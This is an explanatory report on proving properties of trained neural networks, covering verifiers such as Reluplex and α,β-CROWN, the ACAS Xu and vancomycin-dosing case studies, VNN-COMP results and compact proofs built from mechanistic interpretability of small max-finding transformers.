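# Proving properties of models produced by training rather than written by hand

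## What a proof about a program needs, and how training differs from design

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its makers intended. It developed around systems that people write by hand, such as operating systems, compilers and encryption software. Much new software is instead produced by machine learning, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, sometimes billions of them, until the model does well on a set of examples. The people who run the procedure do not choose the individual numbers, and they do not know beforehand how the trained model will solve the task. Image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots are both made this way. Researchers have nonetheless proved things about such models. How much they can prove depends on what a proof about ordinary software requires and how much of that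 is still available after training.

In this report, a property is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false, such as "no input in this region gets that output". A specification is the written set of properties a system should have. A certificate is a proof, or a checkable record of one, that a given system has a given property.

### Proofs about systems that people write

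The most direct kind of proof shows that code meets a specification. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys many examples, including a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, lets information pass between its compartments only through permitted channels. A standard technique for such proofs is to define when two machine states look the same to an attacker, then show from the code that no single step of execution turns two states that look the same into two that look different. Because this holds for every step, it holds for runs of any length.

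This argument works without enumerating the runs because someone who understood the code could choose the right notion of "looks the same" and knew why each operation preserves it.

Once such a proof exists, other people can check it without repeating the work. In proof-carrying code, another technique in Barthe's survey, a program comes with a certificate, which is a machine-checkable proof that the program obeys a safety policy. The recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the program's author.

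Cryptographers also prove statements of a second kind, since they have no way to show outright that nobody will ever break a practical public-key scheme. They show that breaking it would solve a mathematical problem that they believe to be hard. The proof is a recipe: as *On the use of dynamical systems in cryptography* (2024) describes it, the cryptographer gives an explicit method for converting any efficient attacker into an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. Barthe gives the ideal form with numbers in it. For every attacker A on the scheme there is a solver B for the problem such that

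p_A ≤ p_B + ε and t_B ≤ t_A + δ,

where p is a probability of success, t is a running time, and ε and δ are very small. So if no solver of a given speed has more than a one-in-a-million chance, no attacker of about that speed has noticeably more than that either.

The problem is only believed to be hard, and such beliefs are sometimes revised. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, after HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry that nobody had exploited. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the small HAWK-256 size from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. In December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly reported weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography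 that now protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. A reduction is still a valid theorem after such a discovery, but it gives less assurance if the problem it relies on is easier than believed.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key, does not have even a reduction behind it, and confidence in it rests on failed attacks. The 2001 standard came out of a competition whose organisers wanted output that nobody could tell apart from a random shuffling of the possible blocks, and nobody has proved that AES achieves this. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, judges it by how far attackers have got. With a 128-bit key, AES repeats one simple transformation, called a round, 10 times. Against a single secret key, the best attacks that do much better than trying every key reach 7 of the 10 rounds,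 and they need about 2⁹⁷ pairs of plaintext and ciphertext. Attacks on all 10 rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key. In July 2026 Anthropic announced a seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. It does not break the full cipher, and as the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, the attacker would first have to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen plaintexts.

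The designer of a cipher, unlike someone who trains a model, has a short, known algorithm built so that people can reason about it, though not a proof that it is secure. Each round of an AES-type cipher substitutes small chunks of data using a fixed table, mixes the results linearly and adds key material. The table is the only nonlinear part, so its properties largely determine how well the cipher resists linear and differential cryptanalysis, two of the most powerful known attacks, as *Analysis and Comparison of Known and Randomly Generated S-boxes for Block Ciphers* (2025) explains. The designer can examine the whole table for these properties before anyone uses the cipher.

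There are also partial theorems. If any two inputs yield a pair of outputs that is close to a random pair, both of those attacks fail. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) uses this fact to motivate its analysis of simple cipher-like circuits. Designers make these ciphers messy on purpose so that they are hard to untangle, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out, but the mess consists of a few repeated parts, and the designers can write down why each one is there.

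### What training does

A neural network, in its simplest form, is a stack of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between layers, each output of the network would be just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights, a term that usually includes the constants, determine what the network computes.

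To train a network, someone first chooses a loss L, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Call the full list of weights θ. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training repeats one update:

θ → θ − η∇L

Here η is a small positive number, the learning rate. Every weight moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

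A model with one weight, θ, illustrates gradient descent. The model outputs θx, its only training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6, and the loss is the squared error. If θ starts at 1, the model outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.1, the update moves θ to 2.6, which changes the output to 5.2 and reduces the loss to 0.64. Another update gives θ = 2.92, and further updates approach 3, the value that produces the correct answer. Real training does the same with millions or billions of weights at once, and it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time.

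Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. Two runs on the same data with different random choices generally end at different weights, often with a similar loss.

The training update uses the loss as its only measure of quality, so it treats weights that reach a low loss through a tidy method the same as weights that reach it through thousands of small coincidences. A programmer who writes a sorting routine has a reason for each line, even if the comments omit it, but no stage of training requires anyone to come up with such reasons.

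### Known weights, missing reasons

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read all of them, so the common term "black box" is misleading in one respect. The network is a definite mathematical function, just as a polynomial is, so theorems about it are possible in principle, but we lack a short explanation of why it behaves as it does.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny networks that make the difference visible. Both take two numbers x and y, pass them through three ReLU neurons and add up the results with weights. The first, which has hand-picked weights, computes

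ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The last two terms always sum to y. The first term adds x − y when x is larger and nothing otherwise. So the output is the larger of x and y for every pair of real numbers.

The second network has the same shape and weights of the sort that training leaves behind:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07.

Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes, and lists three values: 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These look like slightly inaccurate maximums. Each is within 1 of the true maximum, but this does not hold for all inputs between 0 and 100. At (100, 0), the second neuron switches off and the network returns 107.9.

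The same property provably holds for inputs between 0 and 10. On non-negative inputs the first neuron never switches off, and the other two divide the square into three regions, with a linear formula for the error on each. A linear formula over a region with straight edges is largest and smallest at the corners. There are five corners to check, and the worst error is 0.853, at (10, 0). The three formulas and five values make up a certificate that anyone can verify with a pocket calculator. But this proof hardly explains why the second network works, because it only checks cases, whereas the proof for the first network relies on the reason that network works.

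Each additional ReLU neuron can double the number of cases, so the main difficulty in checking finished weights is the amount of computation. Bollig shows that an algorithm can, in principle, decide any property of a ReLU network that combines linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The algorithm replaces each neuron with a two-way choice (the sum is at most zero and the output is zero, or the sum is positive and the output equals it) and then decides the resulting formula about real numbers. In practice, though, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

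A verifier is a program that takes a model and a property and tries to prove the property. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can confirm every true property, given enough time. Testing a few points and declaring the property true is unsound, as (100, 0) shows. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound. The useful middle ground is a fast, sound method that sometimes answers "don't know". For example, the hand-written maximum network never outputs more than 1 on inputs between 0 and 1. A method that tracks the range of each neuron separately finds that ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y) can each reach 1. It can only guarantee an output of at most 2, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two cannot both reach 1 on the same input.

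Even a sound and complete verifier needs a property to check, and for many tasks nobody can write down the obvious one. Bollig gives the example of an animal classifier. A formula that picked out exactly the pictures of dogs would make the network unnecessary. People can write down narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image leave its label alone, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's sex, or that a small network agrees with the large one it replaces. Hand-written systems have a milder form of the same problem. Mouha notes that an attacker who can measure timing may recover the key from a vulnerable AES implementation in minutes without breaking the cipher's mathematics, because the mathematical description does not include running time.

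### Where a guarantee can rest

The weights are not the only thing that a theorem can be about. Guarantees for trained models rest in five places:

- The training algorithm is a short program that people wrote, so proofs about it look much like proofs about other programs, and they cover every model it might produce. Differential privacy is a property of this kind: adding or removing one training record barely changes the probability of any resulting model.
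- The training data matter when a theorem assumes something about them, for instance that they are independent random draws from the population the model will meet later, or that an attacker altered no more than a stated number of records.
- The finished weights support statements about one particular model, like the error bound of 0.853 above. If someone changes the weights, the old proof no longer applies as it stands.
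- A procedure around the model can have a property that the model itself lacks. An engineer might run a classifier on many randomly disturbed copies of an input and take the majority answer. A theorem about the vote can then hold whatever the classifier's weights are.
- The output is sometimes something that people can check without trusting its source. When a model writes a program together with a proof that the program is correct, a proof checker can settle the matter, and the weights that produced them drop out of the argument.

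The strongest guarantees also cover every input in some region, while weaker ones give only the probability that a property holds for a random input. For Bollig's second network, "within 1 of the maximum" does not hold everywhere on the square of inputs between 0 and 100, but it holds with a probability of about 97 per cent for a point drawn uniformly at random from that square. Whether this is good enough depends on who supplies the inputs, because an adversary will choose them from the other 3 per cent.

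Other guarantees give probabilities over random training runs, and sometimes over the random draw of training data too. These probabilities describe the process that made the model. Suppose someone proves that at most one run in a hundred yields a model with an error rate above 5 per cent. That theorem can be correct even if the one model a company trained and shipped came from one of those runs.

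## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proving a property of finished weights

The neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test case for proofs about finished weights. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers had worked out advice for many encounters in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. So the developers trained neural networks to imitate the table, and these fit into less than 3 megabytes.

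Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers picked nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five variables as input and has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, with about 13,000 weights. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

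An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for every situation between the entries, and no finite set of tests can cover all of those. For this reason, Katz and colleagues considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work insufficient.

### One property in words and in symbols

The general form of the problem, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it, is

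for all x in X, ψ(f(x)),

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. Take the third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. In words, if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, X contains the inputs with

- 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 (feet)
- −0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ 0.06 (radians)
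- relative heading ≥ 3.10 (radians, where π would be exactly opposite)
- own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960 (feet per second)

and ψ(y) means that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores in y.

The formal property is weaker than its description in words. At these distances and speeds, two aircraft at the same height would meet in under a second. The condition ψ also allows any of the four turns, including one towards the intruder.

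The Reluplex algorithm searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output violates ψ. If there is none, the property holds. Without the ReLUs, the problem would be a system of linear inequalities, which the simplex method solves efficiently. Reluplex gives every neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time. If it has fixed the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that a neuron can only be on or can only be off. After splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, it often had no undecided ones left.

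| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
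| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
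| 10. Intruder far away, on a network for another situation: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

That makes 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 timeouts, in about ten days of computing time without the timeouts. (Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so its authors stopped short of claiming full soundness for the program.)

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and that the specification needed changing. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

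Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the property that every input within a distance δ of a given input gets the same label. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove this for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1, because more neurons can be either on or off in a larger region.

### Bound propagation by hand

Most current verifiers start from bound propagation: they compute, layer by layer, ranges that must contain every value the network can take on X. A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show the method and its weakness. Let

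u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = u + v,

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2.

We first use plain intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so u does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so v lies between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges for u and v gives an output between 0 and 3, and this last step makes the bound too loose to prove the property. An output of 3 requires u = 2, which happens only when both inputs are 1, and v = 1, which happens only when x₂ is 0. As in the hand-written maximum network, no single input can produce both values.

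A better method uses linear formulas to keep track of the inputs that u and v share. The neuron u is never off on this region, so u = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The neuron v can be on or off, but for z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So

output ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

This is tighter than 3 and still not enough.

We consider two cases for v. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then v = x₁ − x₂ and the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ < x₂, then v = 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds.

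This procedure is branch and bound. A verifier computes bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it splits on an undecided neuron or cuts the input region in two. It repeats the process on each part until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample, or run out of time. Computing bounds alone is sound but incomplete, and branching makes the verifier complete but may require up to 2ᵏ cases for k undecided neurons.

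The straight line above is an instance of a general rule. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a lower bound. The method CROWN chains such lines from the output back to the inputs, and its refinement α-CROWN tunes the slopes λ by gradient ascent to tighten the result. Tighter bounds matter more as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the intermediate neurons of digit classifiers, the final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 for a four-layer network and by 750 or more for a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound but far too wide to prove anything.

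### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. The rest of the proof turns 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find out whether setting each variable to true or false can satisfy them all.

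Write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not r" becomes 1 − r. A clause with the three parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up all n clauses. Its output reaches n exactly when every clause is true, so the property "the output is always below n" is false exactly when the formula has a solution. A few more neurons force each input to be close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and on every other problem in NP.

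Almost all computer scientists believe that this is impossible. If they are right, every complete verifier becomes impractically slow on some family of growing networks. The theorem gives no running time for a particular network of fixed size. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than anyone could ever enumerate, yet Reluplex refuted property 8 with 116,697 splits, nested at most 69 deep. Nor does difficulty depend only on the function that a network computes. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to prove, by making neurons undecided that had been safely on or off. (Networks that someone has tampered with on purpose raise harder problems, which belong with backdoors.)

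A single input can certify that a property fails, but certifying that it holds may take a long list of cases. Unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, some true properties have no short proof of any kind.

### How far verifiers have got

Verifiers have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half the participants, and 9 extended ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 regular instances, and the runner-up,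 NeuralSAT, solved 2,437.

The 2026 edition was larger, with 13 tools from eleven teams, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

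The 94 per cent figure covers only benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include. Nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 weights. For ACAS Xu, the competition allows 116 seconds per instance, whereas property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without branching. It completed 544 proofs, though it produced results on only 17 benchmarks. Much of the winner's lead in proofs probably comes from branching.

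The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a small enough change to the input leaves most neurons firmly on or off. Architecture also affects difficulty. Language models are transformers, and the competition has a benchmark for vision transformers, which classify images. Its two networks have two and three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Their designers shrank them so that verification might succeed.

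Tools also give wrong answers, although each one loses them 150 points and a right answer gains only 10. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. To catch such errors, the organisers include problems with known answers, among them 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas. They would eventually like to require a checkable proof with every "property holds" answer. Until then, most such answers depend on the program that produced them being correct, and they are not certificates in the sense used here.

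Memory also limits network size. Bound propagation normally keeps the weights and the coefficients of all the linear formulas on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread them over two. Splitting the computation nearly halved peak memory but required the loose intervals described above. Their other approach stores the weights in pieces and reassembles one layer at a time. It reproduced the single-processor bounds bit for bit and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. It also completed a proof for an image classifier from the competition. Once branching starts, however, the adjustable slopes take more memory than the weights, and this approach does not split them.

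### Training a network so that it can be verified

Unlike ordinary training, interval-bound training takes into account how hard the network will be to verify. For each training image, the program passes intervals covering every image within a distance ε through the network to find the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. Gradient descent then lowers a loss computed from these worst-case scores. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the intervals prove that the network is robust for that image.

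In the example with two neurons, the interval bound was 3 and the true maximum was 2. Training on the bound favours weights for which the bound is close to the true maximum. Such weights can represent fewer functions, which reduces accuracy. Many recent methods therefore train only partly on the bound. MTL-IBP, for instance, averages the interval loss with the loss on the worst image that an actual attack can find.

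Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained with MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these networks lose considerable accuracy in exchange for protection against changes that people would barely notice. Ordinary training gets well over 90 per cent of the test images right. With ε = 2/255, a change of at most two brightness levels per colour value, the standard-width network gets 83.54 per cent right, and 66.04 per cent of all test images are both classified correctly and proved robust by α,β-CROWN. With ε = 8/255, the figures drop to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent.

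For ε = 2/255 there is also a wider network, which has higher ordinary accuracy (85.37 per cent) and lower certified accuracy (60.28 per cent) than the narrower one. It is not known which is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of images for the wider network and 6.58 per cent for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, and the narrower network's anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image, so even networks trained for verification can be too hard to verify fully.

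### From a network to the system around it

None of the ACAS Xu proofs shows that aircraft which follow the advice avoid each other. Proving that would require a model of how aircraft move and an argument about a whole sequence of decisions. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) supplies the equivalents for a simpler system, a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The doses must be high enough to cure the infection without damaging the kidneys.

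The network takes the drug concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose every 12 hours. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons and was trained on simulated patients. The goal is to show that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, C, however many doses the patient receives. A network verifier cannot check this property directly because it involves exponential decay and unlimited time.

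The researchers found a property of one decision that is enough. In their model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration by at most K·D, where K is a constant that depends on the patient. So they ask the verifier to prove that

c + K·f(c) ≤ C for every concentration c from 0 to C,

where f(c) is the dose the network chooses, and the temperature, cell count, age and weight may take any values in stated clinical ranges. This is linear in the network's input and output, and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can check it.

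The rest is a proof by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose the concentration is within the limit when a dose is due. The gap between doses is long enough for all earlier doses to have peaked, so what remains of them can only decline. The new dose adds at most K times its size, and the property keeps the total below C. The concentration is therefore still within the limit when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies to every later dose.

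Sirman and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The network property enters Rocq as an axiom, without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou or in the software connecting it to Rocq could invalidate the result. The model of the body is simple, treating it as a single compartment. For many other systems, no linear property of the network will suffice. The researchers also did not evaluate how well the network doses, and the theorem does not show that it doses well, since a controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it.

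The formal definition of "total concentration" also adds up only the doses that the controller has given, so any drug already in the blood at the start drops out of the calculation after the first decision. The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals usually give vancomycin by drip for severe infections. People have to look for such mismatches themselves, because Rocq can check only that a theorem follows from its definitions.

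### Which properties fit the form

The form "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))" works best when the inputs are a few physical quantities. An engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" with a handful of inequalities, and a doctor can define a range of concentrations the same way.

A verifier can also use two copies of a network to compare its outputs on two related inputs. This lets it check monotonicity (a larger input never gives a smaller output) and some kinds of fairness. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a credit decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute changes, and whether similar applicants get similar results. The tool can also treat the weights as uncertain within given ranges, and it handles video classifiers and networks that work on graphs. When an exact proof isn't feasible, it uses sampling, which gives a probability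 instead of a proof. Using two copies doubles the number of neurons, though. Katz and colleagues used two copies to try to prove robustness for all inputs at once, and succeeded only on small networks.

Photographs are harder, as with Bollig's animal classifier, because nobody can write the inequalities. Local robustness avoids this problem by considering only pictures close to a given one. The competition also includes another approach, in which a second trained network generates pictures of a car ahead from a few numbers, and the two networks are verified together. The theorem then covers every picture the generator can produce from those numbers, but it doesn't show that real cars look like those pictures.

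The gap is wider still for language. One competition benchmark concerns a filter that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers took each such question, used a language model and other tools to produce paraphrases, and used another model to turn every version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to prove is that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers infinitely many points, but most of them probably don't correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the same question can fall outside the box.

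## A transformer that finds the largest number: shorter proofs from knowing how a model works

The verifiers in VNN-COMP ignore how a network does its task, whereas the proof for Bollig's hand-written maximum network relied on why the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations for trained networks by working out a network's algorithm from its weights. Knowing the correct algorithm should make a proof shorter.

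Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on trained models that output the largest of several numbers, a task similar to that of Bollig's networks. According to the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross came to the subject from hand-written software, having been on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

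### The task and the longest proof

The models are small transformers that read K whole numbers from 0 to 63. The main experiment uses K = 4 and 151 models trained from different random starting points. Each model has a single layer with one attention head (explained below) and no ReLU neurons. Training used 384,000 sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of those possible, and the trained models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all possible sequences.

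The theorem states that a given model's accuracy on a random sequence is at least some number b. Its proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, made once by hand, that a certain program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The second is the record of running that program on the given model's weights. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

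The most obvious program tries every sequence. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 of them, and the researchers estimate that checking them all takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input multiplies the count of sequences by 64. For K = 20, the program would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, a billion trillion times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A program that always returns zero is also valid and needs almost no computation, but its result is useless. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including the brute-force one, and also tried them on 604 further models, with K = 5, 10 and 20.

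### How the models find the largest number

An attention head gives each number in the sequence a score s, which may depend on the last number as well. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

These attention weights change with every input, unlike the trained weights. Each number in the sequence also contributes a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The model averages these lists using the attention weights, adds a list that depends mainly on the last number (the direct path), and outputs the answer with the highest total.

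Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number. The score rises by 1.24 on average from one number to the next, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as the one below it. In the list that a number contributes, the entry for that number is on average about 22 higher than the entries for the other answers. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

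With these averages, in the sequence 7, 12, 40, 41, 41 gets 77 per cent of the attention, 40 gets 23 per cent and the others get almost none, so the answer 41 leads 40 by about 12. In 40, 40, 40, 41, 41 gets 53 per cent and the three 40s together get 47 per cent, which reduces the lead to about 1.5. The direct path has entries of about 2.5, so it could reverse that lead. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

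### How each piece of understanding cuts the cost

Fix a wrong answer. Let cᵢ be what the i-th number adds to its lead over the right answer, and D what the direct path adds. The wrong answer loses if D + a₁c₁ + … + a_Kc_K is negative. Since the attention weights add up to 1, we can multiply by their common denominator and get

e^(s₁)(c₁ + D) + … + e^(s_K)(c_K + D) < 0.

Each position now has its own term. If we ignore the small effects of position, the worst case is when all the free places hold the same number, the one with the largest term. A model that gets this sequence right also gets every other way of filling those places right. So the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For K = 4, that makes fewer than 180,000 combinations if the program assumes the worst order for each. This assumption weakens the result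 only slightly, because order has little effect on these models' output.

This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, to 2²⁵ operations, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. The model's actual accuracy is higher, because the proof has to count some sequences as errors even though the model gets them right. For instance, if the model might fail on 40, 40, 40, 41, the proof also has to count 40, 12, 5, 41 as an error.

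The next step uses the fact that smaller numbers get less attention whatever the last number is. The program groups all numbers at least g below the largest and assumes the worst score and the worst contribution found among them, even if these belong to different numbers. This leaves about 6,300 cases. The proof no longer covers any sequence in which another number comes within g of the largest without equalling it, and the proved accuracy drops to 70.2 per cent.

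It would be 34.9 per cent without a further trick. Suppose one term of a sum is about y and another is about −y, for some y between 0 and 10. Minimising each term separately and adding the results gives about −10, although the sum is always about 0. Interval bounds lose information in the same way. The trick is to move the average of one term into the other before minimising, which lets the program avoid much of this loss.

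Finally, the 64 × 64 table of attention scores is nearly a product of two lists, one for the last number and one for the number that receives attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one in the table. The program can therefore use the two lists and bound the remainder, without multiplying out the weight matrices that produce the table. It can treat the direct path similarly.

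In the cost formulas below, v is the number of possible inputs (64) and d is the length of the model's internal vectors (32).

| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations, K = 4 | Proved accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Proved accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | v^(K+1)·K·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) | 2¹⁴⁸ | 99.5% (estimated from samples, not proved) |
| At most three different numbers | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
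| Smaller numbers lumped together | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Approximate score table and direct path | v²K² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2²⁴ | 52.6% |
| The same, with a faster limit on the remainders | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2²⁴ | 32.1% |

The second row is the most successful proof. It removes K from the exponent, and for K = 20 it proves 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes, where brute force is infeasible. The last two rows give up a lot of accuracy for no visible saving in computation at this size. The complexity of all the shorter proofs still includes the term v²d, because the researchers found no shortcut for checking the table that does the copying. They could see that the table copies, but not how the matrices behind it produce that result.

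These certificates are weaker than a machine-checked proof. The general arguments are written on paper, the argument for the lumped proofs is only a sketch, and the theorems assume exact arithmetic, while the program rounds its results.

### Leftovers that nobody can explain

The remainder of the score table is a product of four matrices that look like random noise. It could make a small number score higher than a larger one, so the proof must put an upper limit on the difference between any two entries in a row. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the largest such difference is 1.85. On the same scale, going up by one number raises the score by about 7, so the remainder does little harm.

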